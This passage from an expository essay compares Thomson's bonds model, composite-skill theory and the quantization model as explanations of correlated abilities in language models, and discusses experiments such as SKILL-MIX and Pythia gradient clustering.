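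The first experimental hint is consistent with this, but it would also be expected if there were no overlap. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) compares 7-billion-parameter models that kept all their training targets for recalling capital cities with models that kept only 30% of them. All the models kept every target for recalling countries, and on that task the two groups differed by 0.09 logits, about the difference between a probability of 50% and one of 52%.

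Correlations also don't reflect subskills that all test-takers share, because a bond contributes to the correlation between two tests only if test-takers differ on it. Every model on a modern leaderboard can parse an English sentence, so parsing adds almost nothing to the correlation between law and chemistry tests. But a model that lost this ability would fail both. Spillover from withholding a basic subskill can therefore be far larger than test correlations across finished models suggest.

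### Whether data can tell the two models apart

For decades psychologists mostly ignored Thomson's model. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, restated it in modern terms and showed that it is statistically impossible to distinguish from Spearman's. When there are many bonds, each score is the sum of many small independent parts, so scores follow a bell curve, and their averages, variances and correlations determine their whole distribution. Both models can produce the same values for all three, so collecting more scores would not help distinguish them.

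A follow-up, *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013), showed how to fit the bonds model to test results and estimate a person's "power" or "mental capacity", which is analogous to *g* but not equivalent to it. The model also allows the brain to make several passes through the test items. Extra dimensions in the scores then describe the items, whereas in Spearman's model they would represent extra abilities.

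Spearman had objected that with so many bonds, everyone's total would be about the same, so all people would be equally able. *Measuring mental capacity* answers that people need not have the same number of bonds. Thomson had given the same answer, arguing that people, like tests, are samples of bonds, and that some people have many and others few.

The drawback of this answer is that the bonds are no longer independent. If some people have many more bonds than others, a person who has one bond is more likely to have any other. The total number of bonds then behaves much like a general factor.

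In *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, Cosma Shalizi suggests looking beyond correlations to the geometry of the scores. In a one-factor model with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, someone whose *g* is one standard deviation above average has expected scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and someone two standard deviations above average has double those. Everyone's expected scores therefore lie on one straight line in four dimensions. The bonds model doesn't have this restriction if there are more bonds than tests, so a person's expected scores might be 0.8 on test 1 and −0.2 on test 2.

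Shalizi offers this tentatively and wonders whether he has missed something. One difficulty is that nobody observes expected scores directly, only noisy ones. Noise is less of a problem with language models, because a tester can run the same model on the same benchmark many times and average the results. This is hard to do with people, who remember the questions.

A more serious problem is that the geometric test works only if the specific remainder in the factor model is random error, and Tredoux says that Spearman never thought of it that way. If the remainder is a lasting aptitude for one particular test, expected scores fall off the line in Spearman's model too, and the geometry can't distinguish the models.

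Training experiments can be more informative, but one measurement of spillover to other tests is not enough to tell the two models apart. In the bonds model, raising test 1's bonds evenly lifts the other tests by 0.56, 0.48 and 0.40. In the one-factor model, training would lift them by the same amounts if it raised *g* by 0.8 standard deviations and the rest of test 1's gain came from its specific remainder.

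The models do predict different proportions of spillover. In the one-factor model, any spillover goes through *g*, so tests 2, 3 and 4 must always gain in the ratio 7 to 6 to 5, however the developer trains test 1. In the bonds model, 1,505 bonds serve only tests 1 and 2, so training that raised only these bonds would improve test 2 but not tests 3 and 4. If different ways of training the same skill improved different related skills, that would favour overlap over a single factor.

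### Tredoux's objections

Tredoux argues that the bonds model is Spearman's model in another form. Any bond can in principle add points on any test item, so each one is already a piece of general ability. On this reading, Thomson assumed general intelligence from the start, divided it into parts, and presented the parts, which Tredoux calls "a gaggle of little gs", as an alternative to it. Tredoux also denies that chance explains the correlations, since their expected values depend only on how rich the tests are.

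He is right that random draws of useless elements would produce no correlations, so Thomson has to assume that a bond helps on every test that uses it. But it doesn't follow that bonds are parts of *g*. Spearman's *g* contributes to every test, whereas fewer than 3% of the bonds in the four-test example do, and no die in the dice experiment counted towards more than half of the tests. A uniform general ability also couldn't produce the uneven spillover that the bonds model allows.

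Tredoux also objects that Thomson never described a mechanism. If a test samples bonds, something in the mind has to split the task into parts that single bonds can handle, keep the bonds from all working on the same part, and combine the partial answers. Hard problems usually have steps that depend on earlier steps. Tredoux argues that any explicit account of this process makes the bonds depend on one another, whereas the derivation assumes they are independent.

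Thomson would reply that he never offered a mechanism. He used "bond" to mean only some simple part of the causes behind performance, and he wrote that the joint effect of several bonds need not be the sum of their separate effects. Shalizi likewise says that he doesn't mean his own version, which has thousands of independent abilities, "as a serious depiction of how thought works", as quoted in the LessWrong post *g, a Statistical Myth*. The post still expresses a wish for a believable model of thought that has nothing like *g* in it and fits the data.

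The reply is a good defence of the 1916 argument, because a counterexample doesn't have to be realistic. But someone who uses the model to predict the effects of training is relying on it as a description, so Tredoux's complaint applies in full.

In one of his puzzles, the number of bonds in a mind doubles overnight. If each test drew the same number of bonds as before, at random from the larger pool, the correlation between tests 1 and 2 would drop from 0.56 to 0.28. If each test drew the same share of the pool, the correlation would stay at 0.56. Thomson's theory gives no reason to expect one result over the other. This gap matters little for people, but it matters for language models because developers often enlarge them.

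### What a bond could be in a language model

Thomson's candidates for human bonds included "pieces of information we have acquired, skills we have practiced, little habits of thought". For a language model, the closest matches would be the facts, procedures and habits it picks up from text, such as the boiling point of ethanol, long division, or checking whether a question contains a negation.

A group of parameters that matters for some tasks but not others would be closer to a bond than a single parameter is, if researchers who trace circuits inside models can find such groups. In most models, nearly every parameter takes part in nearly every prediction, so if each parameter were a bond, every test would use nearly all the bonds and every correlation would be close to 1.

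*SkillEval* (2026) instead starts from a list of skills, estimates how well each model has mastered each one, and checks whether the estimates predict accuracy on held-out questions. The estimates might predict well just because they reflect how good a model is overall, so the analysis first removed each model's overall accuracy. The average correlation across 41 skills was then 0.35. Shuffling the assignment of questions to skills still gave a correlation of 0.22, so the skill labels added some predictive power, but not much.

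The analysis then removed each model's accuracy on 38 subtasks, and the correlation fell to 0.021, so the skill estimates add almost nothing once the subtask scores are known. If the listed skills were bonds that cut across subtasks, a model's success on a skill in one subtask should have helped predict its performance on questions in other subtasks that need the same skill, beyond what the subtask scores predict. The result doesn't rule out such bonds, since the listed skills may match the subtasks too closely to reveal them.

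Thomson's formula assumes that bonds are independent. This is its least realistic assumption for language models, because release date and training budget affect nearly every subskill at once. Even a tiny dependence has a large effect when there are many bonds. If there are 10,000 bonds and every pair correlates at 0.001, the correlation between tests 1 and 2 rises from 0.56 to 0.93, because the small dependences add up while the independent parts average out. The spillover from training test 1 rises only to 0.63.

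In the extreme case where two tests use 5,000 bonds each and share none, the same tiny dependence between bonds makes the tests correlate at 0.83, even though training on one does not improve the other. So once bonds are dependent, the correlation between two tests no longer shows how much training on one would improve the other.

Ilić and Gignac found a mean correlation of 0.73 between benchmark scores. If bonds were independent and all tests equally rich, every test would have to use 73% of all bonds, and a gain of one standard deviation on one benchmark would bring a gain of 0.73 standard deviations on each of the others. Spearman similarly objected that, in people, high correlations would mean each test needs nearly the whole mind.

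Thomson replied that similar tests may draw on the same sub-pool of bonds, so each uses a large share of the sub-pool but a modest share of the mind. Language model benchmarks are alike in many ways, since most consist of written questions with short, checkable answers. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* adds that nobody seems able to build a test that measures only one ability, so some overlap looks unavoidable. Still, part of the 0.73 probably comes from dependence between bonds, so the true spillover is likely smaller.

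The assumption that all elements have equal weight is less damaging. Thomson thought it was only a formality, since anyone can divide a large element into smaller ones of equal size. When the weights differ moderately, the expected correlations hardly change, though individual correlations scatter more widely around Thomson's formula. If one element is very large and every test uses it, however, the model turns into Spearman's. Suppose that reading comprehension varied as much between models as the 10,000 other bonds combined. Tests 1 and 2 would then correlate at 0.84, and most of the spillover would depend on whether the training improved reading. In this sense, the two theories are opposite ends of a scale that runs from many small shared parts to a single large one.

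The assumption that subskills simply add up may be the bonds model's least realistic one for the tasks that developers now care about most. On Thomson's formula, a model with nine of the ten subskills a task needs gets nine tenths of the marks. But a program with one broken function may not run at all, and a proof with one false step is invalid. When every part of a task has to work, missing one subskill lowers the model's score by far more than that subskill's share of the bonds, and learning it could bring a sudden gain on every task where it was the only one missing. Newer relatives of the bonds model relax some of its assumptions. For example, Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory treats general executive processes separately from specific ones.

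## Skills built from other skills

On the composite-skills account, a model's chance of completing a task is the product of its success rates on the subskills, whereas the contributions of Thomson's bonds add up. If a task needs five subskills and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the task 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. Improving all five subskills to 95% raises its completion rate to 77%.

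| Success rate of each subskill | Task that needs 2 subskills | Task that needs 5 | Task that needs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 49% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

Improving one subskill raises the success rate of every task that needs it by the same proportion. If only one of the five improves from 90% to 95%, each of these success rates is multiplied by 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06. The five-subskill task goes from 59% to 62%.

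When a task's success rate is the product of its subskills' success rates, the logarithm of that rate is the sum of the subskills' logarithms. Thomson's formula therefore still works on the logarithms. If the subskills vary independently and equally, two tasks that each need five subskills and share two of them have log success rates that correlate at 2/5.

On the ordinary percentage scale, however, the gain from improving one subskill depends on the others. Suppose training raises one subskill from 50% to 90%. If the other four are at 90%, the task score rises by 26 percentage points. If they are at 50%, it rises by only 2.5. The same training can therefore seem to help a strong model much more than a weak one.

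These figures assume that the subskills fail independently. If five subskills each fail on 10% of questions, the model completes the task 50% of the time when the failures never overlap and 90% of the time when they always do. A model may also have every subskill but be poor at combining them, in which case it will do worse than the product of the subskills' success rates.

### Arora and Goyal's theory

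Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, explain how a model can become competent at combinations of skills that it has hardly ever seen. They don't analyse training itself. They start from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to experiments that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of its training text. The one they use is

loss = 1.61 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

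where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. No model can get below 1.61, because writers often have several reasonable choices for the next word. The other two terms are the excess loss, which comes from the model's own shortcomings. Multiplying both *N* and *D* by ten roughly halves it.

Excess loss matters because it reflects misunderstanding. Arora and Goyal borrow an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A model that gives the councilmen and the demonstrators equal probability has a loss of 0.69 on the question of who feared violence. All of that loss is excess, because human readers know that "they" means the councilmen. The theory assumes that a tester can attach multiple-choice questions like this one to any text, and that a model's average loss on them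 closely tracks its excess loss.

The next ingredient is the skill graph, which has skills on one side and pieces of text on the other. A line connects each text to every skill a reader needs to understand it. Winograd's sentence would have lines to pronoun resolution, to the meaning of "because", and to knowledge about permits and demonstrations. A model's competence on a skill is its success rate on the questions attached to the texts linked to that skill. Its competence on a pair of skills is defined the same way, using texts linked to both. A wrong answer counts against every skill the text needs, even if only one caused the error.

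Suppose there are 100 skills, each text needs 8 of them chosen at random, and a model makes mistakes on 5% of texts. Each skill appears in 8% of texts, so all the mistakes could fall on texts that need pronoun resolution. The model's error rate on that skill would then be 5/8, or 62.5%. But each of those texts also needs seven other skills, so the mistakes are spread across the other 99 skills, which would have an average error rate of 4.4%. A model with a low overall error rate can therefore have a high error rate on a few skills, but not on many at once.

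Arora and Goyal prove a general version of this, which holds no matter which texts the model gets wrong. When each text needs 8 skills and the model makes mistakes on 5% of texts, their formula gives an error rate of about 17% or less on at least 80% of skills. With 16 skills per text, the limit falls to about 13%. They conclude that, for the same loss, more complex text should teach skills better, though they know of no study that has tested this.

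A similar argument applies to combinations of skills. If a larger model makes mistakes on only 2.5% of texts and the texts are joined in random pairs, at most 5% of the joined texts contain a mistake. Each joined text uses 16 skills, which can be treated as 8 random pairs of skills. This is the original situation with pairs of skills in place of single skills, so the guarantee for pairs is as good as the earlier guarantee for single skills. If tenfold growth halves the excess loss, a model must grow tenfold to handle pairs of skills as well as it used to handle single skills, a hundredfold for groups of four, and a thousandfold for groups of eight.

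The multiplication example gives nearly the same answer. A model that gets each skill right 90% of the time gets both skills in a pair right 81% of the time. Halving the error rate on each skill to 5% raises the success rate on pairs to about 90%, and halving it again to 2.5% raises the success rate on groups of four to about 90%.

No training set could contain most of these combinations. With 10,000 skills there are more than 10²⁷ possible groups of eight, while a large training set has about 10¹³ tokens. The model must therefore have learned something that carries over to combinations it hasn't seen.

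Arora and Goyal's argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that texts mix skills at random. If arithmetic appeared only in texts that required no other skill, a model's mistakes could be concentrated in arithmetic while every other skill improved. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as newspapers and mathematics, that draw on the same skills, but they can't predict how quickly the loss will fall in each cluster. Their guarantee also covers *most* skills but not any particular one, so a developer can't use it to determine whether a model will acquire a specific dangerous ability.

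The step from single skills to pairs has another weakness. When the proof joins two texts, it counts two skills as used together even if one was needed only in the first text and the other only in the second. Success on the joined text then shows that the model is reliable enough to get both right, but not that it can apply both to the same problem.

### Tests of combining skills

In *SKILL-MIX*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), including Arora and Goyal, tested whether models can use several skills at once. They collected 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (inferring Q from P and "if P then Q"), and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. A program picked *k* skills and a topic at random, and the model had to illustrate all the skills in at most *k* − 1 sentences about the topic.

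In one test, researchers asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, for a few sentences on duelling that showed self-serving bias, a metaphor, a statistical syllogism and everyday physics. Its duellist called his victory in "this dance with steel" as certain as an object's fall. He described himself as nimble, like most duellists of his reputation, and said uneven ground would be to blame if he lost. When the researchers took the four-skill version of the test themselves, they needed more than seven minutes per question on average.

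GPT-4 also graded the answers, giving one point for each skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. The table gives the percentage of skill combinations on which a model earned every point in the best of three attempts.

| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not run |
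| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28% | 2% | 0% | not run | not run |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 5% | 0% | 0% | not run | not run |

The steep fall is roughly what multiplying the success rates for individual skills would produce. GPT-4's average share of the skill points fell only from 96% with two skills to 84% with six. If it had shown each of six skills independently 84% of the time, it would have shown all six in 35% of cases, not far above the 29% it achieved. For LLaMA-2-70B-Chat with two skills, the same calculation gives 38%, compared with an actual 28%. The comparison is rough because the scores take the best of three attempts.

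Yu and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 was combining skills in new ways. They made the test harder by removing the 17 most common skills and giving no credit when an answer named the skill it was meant to illustrate. GPT-4 earned full marks on 12% of combinations of five skills and 8% of combinations of six. From the frequency of skills and topics in RedPajama, a large public collection of training text, they estimated that at most 7% of the five-skill combinations and 0.1% of the six-skill ones would appear in it. So at least a third of GPT-4's correct answers would use new combinations. The estimate assumes that skills occur independently of one another and that GPT-4's undisclosed training data resembles RedPajama.

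The test ranked some models differently from the usual benchmarks. Alibaba's Qwen-14B-Chat beat LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on general knowledge, programming and school mathematics, but did worse at combining two, three or four skills. Yu and colleagues suspect that some developers trained their models for the popular benchmarks at the expense of general language ability. If so, a model's benchmark scores can rise together without the model getting better at combining skills.

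Such answers are hard to grade. When five researchers graded a small sample, their marks differed more from one another than their average did from GPT-4's marks. Yu and colleagues also used LLaMA-2-70B-Chat as a grader, but it was more lenient and favoured models from its own family.

### Combining as a skill in its own right

If a model's success rate on a combination of skills were the product of its success rates on each skill, improving the individual skills would be enough to improve combinations. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, tested this by training LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, on GPT-4-written texts that each illustrated one, two or three skills. The texts with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical ones, so the model saw logic, reasoning, common sense and similar skills only one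 at a time.

The table gives the percentage of full marks, first on the literary and rhetorical skills and then on the skills the model had practised only one at a time.

| Extra training | One skill | Two skills | Three skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Literary and rhetorical skills* | | | |
| None | 52% | 17% | 2% |
| Single skills | 87% | 15% | 0% |
| Singles, pairs and triples | 89% | 51% | 24% |
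| *Skills practised only singly* | | | |
| None | 46% | 28% | 4% |
| Single skills | 87% | 43% | 5% |
| Singles, pairs and triples | 96% | 78% | 37% |

Training a model on single literary or rhetorical skills made it better at using them individually but not at combining them. Its success rate on one skill rose from 52% to 87%, but its success rate on pairs of skills went from 17% to 15%. If success rates multiplied, the rate on pairs would have risen from 27% to 76%.

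Training on pairs and triples improved the model's ability to combine skills, including skills it had never practised combining. On pairs of these skills, it scored 78%, compared with 43% after training on single skills. Its score for combining four skills also rose, from 1% to 9%, although its training texts never contained more than three. Zhao and colleagues call the ability to combine skills a meta-skill. In terms of the multiplication example, this ability is an extra factor in every composite task, so improving it should improve performance on all of them.

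A second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, gave a less clear-cut result. Training on single skills raised its score on literary and rhetorical pairs from 18% to 43%, and adding pairs and triples to the training raised it to 66%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Mistral was already better at combining skills, so it could make more use of improvements in single skills. The pattern held when they replaced GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus as the grader, which makes it unlikely that GPT-4 had favoured models trained on its own writing. They could not afford to repeat the training with different random starting points. Writing a sentence with a metaphor and a red herring is also very different from designing a working program.

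Texts that combine more skills were also more efficient for teaching a model to combine skills. Training on about 10,000 texts with one or two skills left the score on combining four skills at 1%, while training on 8,000 texts, about 2,000 of which combined three skills, raised it to 11%.

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) found a similar jump in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*. They trained a model on 4,000 single-skill instructions, then added 500 examples that each combined several skills. When the added examples combined two skills each, the model's score on WildBench, a benchmark of complicated user requests, rose from −22.75 to 23.91. They argue that combinations need their own training examples because any particular combination is rare in training text, while single skills are plentiful.

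Wei and colleagues also trained several chat models on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 simple instructions, and the models' WildBench scores fell sharply. Qwen-2.5-7B dropped from 45.4 to −11.4. Wei and colleagues suggest that training on so many single-skill examples made the models forget how to combine skills. The drop could also come from the quality of Alpaca's answers, which may be worse than the developers' data the models had already learned from.

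### The order in which skills appear

If some skills are built from others, a model should learn the parts first. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked this by testing models at many points during pretraining. They propose the implicit curriculum hypothesis, which holds that models acquire skills in a stable order that follows from how the skills are built and is much the same across models. This goes beyond the quantization account, which usually treats units of knowledge as independent.

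Liu and colleagues wrote 91 short tasks, 53 simple and 38 composite. One simple task turns a verb into its "-ing" form, and another puts a word in capitals. The composite of the two turns "run" into "RUNNING". They tested models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters from four open families, whose developers had published copies saved during training. They count a task as emerging at the first saved copy that passes a fixed accuracy, 80% in the main analysis.

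Skills emerged in a similar order across models. Copying and working out whom a simple pronoun refers to came early. Changing case came next, followed by word forms such as plurals, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally harder and composite tasks. The rank correlation between the task orders of two models averaged 0.81 across 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. It was 0.87 for Amber and Crystal, even though Amber was trained mostly on ordinary text and Crystal on a mixture with a lot of code.

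The paper reports 45 pairs of models but describes only nine models, which make 36 pairs. Its table of correlations includes a tenth model, Pythia-2.8B, which brings the total to 45. A separate check with nine models and 36 pairs gave average correlations of 0.86 when the threshold was 50% and 0.79 when a model had to stay above 80% for three saved copies in a row. The discrepancy in the model count doesn't affect the conclusion.

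The correlation depends much more on how Liu and colleagues define emergence. They also tried a relative threshold, where a task emerges once a model reaches a given fraction of its own best score on that task. The average correlation then fell to 0.53 for a threshold of half and 0.50 for 80%, and for some pairs of models it was below 0.1. They argue that relative thresholds mislead for weak models. A model whose best translation accuracy is 10% reaches 80% of its best at an accuracy of 8%, when it still can't translate. This is reasonable, but a fixed threshold has the opposite bias. Any model reaches 80% early on easy tasks, so tasks could emerge in a similar order across models simply because the same tasks are easy for all of them, whether or not one task depends on another.

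Comparing composites with their parts tests dependence more directly. Of 76 cases, 54 (71%) followed the hypothesis, with the composite emerging no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases it emerged before one part, and in 3 before both. Liu and colleagues don't explain how 38 composites produced 76 cases. If the order were random and there were no ties, the composite would come last in only a third of cases, so 71% is well above chance. But the hypothesis originally required every part to emerge no later than the composite, and 29% of cases broke that rule.

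Some details of the test favour the hypothesis. Ties count as successes, and so do composites that never emerged when their parts did. Of the 38 composites, 12 ask the model to write its answer backwards, which the models almost never managed. Other details count against the hypothesis. All three cases where a composite beat both parts involve finding a first letter. The simple task uses a whole sentence, while the composite asks for the first letter of a single word, so the supposed part may have been harder. Liu and colleagues built the composites to depend on the simple tasks, but they note that a model need not solve them that way. It could learn "running" and "RUNNING" as separate facts.

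They then examined whether the models' internal activity reflects the same structure. For each task, they averaged a model's internal activity at the end of prompts it answered correctly, which gives a list of numbers called a function vector. They predicted each composite task's learning curve (its accuracy over training) from the curves of the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar function vectors. On 26 composites, the average R², the share of variation in a curve that the prediction captured, ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across nine models.

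These numbers are good, but R² here is a squared correlation, so a predicted curve with the right shape can score well even if it is too high or too low. For the smallest model, Pythia-410M, the predictions were off by an average of 0.195 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method also needs correct answers to compute a function vector, so it can reconstruct how a model learned a task but can't predict how it will learn a task that no version of the model has yet solved.

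When Liu and colleagues used only the simple tasks to make predictions, the average error rose for every model, with a mean increase of 0.135. They infer that composite tasks share something that their parts lack. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that combining skills is partly a separate skill, but it doesn't show that the models reuse their subskills.

### Bottlenecks and mutual help

Two theories from psychology also explain the positive manifold without a single general ability, and they imply different kinds of spillover.

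*Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) keeps Thomson's idea that tests sample overlapping processes, but divides the processes into two kinds. General executive processes, such as controlling attention, are used in verbal, numerical and spatial tests, while specific processes are used in tests in only one area. As Burgoyne et al. (2022) describe the theory, the general processes make all tests correlate, and the specific ones make tests in the same area correlate more strongly. General processes act as bottlenecks, because a person who loses track of a problem can't make up for it by knowing more about the subject.

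Suppose a model's score is its success rate on a general process, such as following a long instruction, multiplied by its success rate on the subject. With 50% on the general process and 80% on both law and chemistry, it scores 40% in each. Raising its knowledge of law to 95% adds 7.5 points in law and nothing in chemistry, while raising the general process to 70% adds 16 points in both. Training therefore helps across subjects only if it improves the general process, which is the bottleneck here. The meta-skill that Zhao and colleagues found behaves somewhat like such a process, since practice at combining literary skills also helped with logic and common sense.

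Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that IQ is a formative index of specific abilities rather than a measure of a general one. So an overall score can be an index, as the summary account holds, even if spillover is large.

*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) proposed mutualism, the idea that abilities help one another grow. A child with a larger vocabulary reads more easily, and reading enlarges the vocabulary. In the model, abilities that start out unrelated become correlated as they develop.

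The simplest case has two abilities, each with its own limit, which is the level it would reach alone:

ability 1 = limit 1 + *m* × ability 2

ability 2 = limit 2 + *m* × ability 1

*m* measures how much each ability helps the other. If both limits are 10 and *m* is 0.5, each ability settles at 20. If the limits vary independently and equally from person to person, the abilities correlate at 2*m*/(1 + *m*²), which is 0.8 in this case. But training that raises ability 1 by one standard deviation raises ability 2 by only 0.5 standard deviations, so the correlation overstates how much training one ability improves the other. If a child never develops ability 1, ability 2 reaches only 10 instead of 20.

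Mutualism implies that the general factor becomes stronger as abilities develop. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested this on 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The factor grew slightly stronger up to about age 10, but much or all of the increase seemed to come from differences in how many tests each age group took. The analysis therefore did not confirm the theory, though it had important limitations. An equivalent test for language models would follow many models through pretraining and check whether their scores on different tasks become more strongly correlated. Two skills could also improve each other, for example if text about programming improved logical reasoning and text about logic improved programming.

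### Which skills a developer could isolate

When one skill is part of another, the spillover runs mainly in one direction. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on each of four subskills: reading, arithmetic, chemistry knowledge and poetry knowledge. Bookkeeping needs reading and arithmetic. Working out quantities for a chemical reaction needs reading, arithmetic and chemistry knowledge. Recognizing a sonnet needs reading and poetry knowledge. The table shows what happens if withholding one subskill cuts the success rate on that subskill to 10%.

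| Subskill withheld | Bookkeeping | Chemical quantities | Recognizing a sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 73% | 81% |
| Chemistry | 81% | 8% | 81% |
| Arithmetic | 9% | 8% | 81% |
| Reading | 9% | 8% | 9% |

Chemistry can be withheld without affecting the other tasks here, because none of them depends on it. Withholding arithmetic ruins every task that uses it, and withholding reading ruins all of them. The correlation between bookkeeping and chemical quantities would not show which skills other tasks depend on, because a correlation has no direction.

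Withholding a prerequisite skill can also hurt performance far more than extra training on that skill can help. If a model already gets simple arithmetic right 99% of the time, perfecting its arithmetic would raise its success rate on each dependent task by only about 1%, but without arithmetic it would fail all of them.

Even a skill that no other skill depends on can be hard to withhold from a language model if the model can learn all its parts from other text, as the bonds model allows. The language model would still have to combine the parts, but Zhao and colleagues' model could combine logic and common sense without having practised them together. Withholding works better when the skill depends on facts that appear nowhere else in the training data.

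If this account is right, a developer could withhold specialized chemical knowledge from a model with little damage to its bookkeeping, but withholding arithmetic would damage both its bookkeeping and its chemistry.

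## Units of knowledge learned in order of use

On the quantization account, two tests can correlate perfectly even if they share no subskills. Models learn units of knowledge in roughly the same order, so a model that has learned more of them tends to score higher on every test.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tries to explain why a language model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows, while particular abilities seem to appear suddenly at a certain size. It proposes that knowledge comes in discrete pieces, called quanta after Max Planck's discrete packets of energy. A network has either learned a quantum or it hasn't. Each new quantum causes a small, sudden drop in the loss, and the smooth curve averages over a great many of these drops.

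A quantum might be a fact, a procedure for adding numbers or some other basic skill. Some quanta help predict text far more often than others, and learning those lowers the loss most. Michaud and colleagues therefore assume that a well-trained network learns quanta in order from most to least often used, which they call the Q Sequence. Larger networks, and networks trained on more text, get further along the sequence.

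### From frequency of use to loss

The other assumption is that frequencies of use follow a power law. If quantum 1 is the most used, the share of predictions that need quantum *k* is proportional to

*k*^−(α+1)

where α is a positive number. With α = 1, text calls for quantum 2 a quarter as often as quantum 1, and for quantum 10 a hundredth as often.

Suppose that each prediction needs only one quantum, and that its loss is *b* if the network lacks the quantum and *a* if the network has it. A network that has learned the first *n* quanta then has a loss of *a*, plus (*b* − *a*) times the share of predictions that need a quantum beyond *n*. To find that share, add up *k*^−(α+1) for every *k* above *n*. The area under the curve is a good approximation to this sum:

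∫ from *n* to ∞ of *x*^−(α+1) d*x* = *n*^−α / α

The excess loss falls as *n*^−α. With α = 1, a network with 10 quanta lacks the one it needs for 5.8% of predictions, and a network with 20 lacks it for 3.0%.

Deriving a law that relates loss to network size also requires assuming that every quantum occupies the same number of parameters. A network with *N* parameters can then hold a number of quanta proportional to *N*, and its excess loss falls as *N*^−α.

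For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network learns a quantum once the training set contains some minimum number of examples that use it. With *D* examples in total, about *D* × *k*^−(α+1) of them use quantum *k*, up to a constant. The last quantum to reach the minimum is therefore the one where *k*^(α+1) is proportional to *D*, which gives

*n* proportional to *D*^(1/(α+1))

excess loss proportional to *D*^−(α/(α+1))

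The exponent for data is always smaller than the exponent for parameters, because each further quantum is rarer than the last and takes more text to learn. With α = 1, a developer needs four times as much text to halve the excess loss but only twice as many parameters.

The published scaling law that Arora and Goyal used has exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. Given the parameter exponent, the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.34/1.34, or about 0.25. This is close to 0.28, but many other theories would also put the two exponents near each other.

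### Tests on toy data and on a language model

Michaud and colleagues first built a dataset that satisfied their assumptions. Each input contained 100 random bits and a label for one of 500 subtasks, and the network had to work out whether three bits specific to that subtask added up to an odd or an even number. Subtask *i* appeared with a frequency proportional to *i*^−1.4, so α was 0.4. Networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. Each subtask went from unsolved to solved quite abruptly, while the overall loss fell smoothly. The results were noisier when the researchers varied network size than when they varied the data, possibly because the random starting point affected which subtasks a network learned.

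*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) repeated this kind of experiment with 64 subtasks. The overall loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical subtask. Both experiments show that sudden learning can produce smooth curves, but they are not evidence that ordinary text is made up of separate subtasks, because the researchers built the subtasks into the experiments.

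For language, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes trained on the same text. They recorded each model's loss on about 10 million tokens and looked at how the loss on individual tokens changed with model size. On some tokens, it dropped sharply between one size and the next. They call these predictions monogenic, after traits that depend on a single gene, because one quantum would be enough to explain them. On most tokens, the loss fell over several increases in size. They call these predictions polygenic, meaning that several quanta each help a little.

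The same distinction applies to benchmarks. If all the questions on a test depend on one quantum, models will fail the test up to some size and pass it beyond that. If the test depends on quanta scattered along the sequence, scores will rise steadily. A test that needs many quanta can still show a jump if they are close together in the sequence. The quanta behind a polygenic prediction have additive effects, so learning half of them helps, unlike learning half the parts of a composite skill.

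To find actual quanta, Michaud and colleagues looked at gradients. The gradient for a token shows how changing each parameter would change the loss on that token. If two tokens have similar gradients, the model is probably using the same parts to predict both. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly with a probability above 90%, and grouped them by the similarity of their gradients. Most of the 400 groups contained a single predicted token, usually predicted for a consistent reason. One group contained different numbers that each continued a numerical sequence.

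The sizes of the groups provide a rough check on the power law. The loss of the Pythia models fell with an exponent of 0.083, so frequencies of use should fall as *k*^−1.083. The measured exponent was −1.24 for groups ranked 100th to 1,000th by size. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, call the measurement "quite imprecise", and describe the match as only very rough. The measurement is just as compatible with an exponent of −1.34, which follows from the parameter exponent of 0.34 in Arora and Goyal's scaling law.

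The method also assumes that each token depends on a single quantum, although most tokens in the same study appeared to depend on several. So the language results are a first attempt at measuring quanta, and the idea that knowledge in language models comes in discrete units is still a conjecture.

### A general factor without shared parts

What the model implies for test scores is a derivation from its assumptions, not something that Michaud and colleagues measured.

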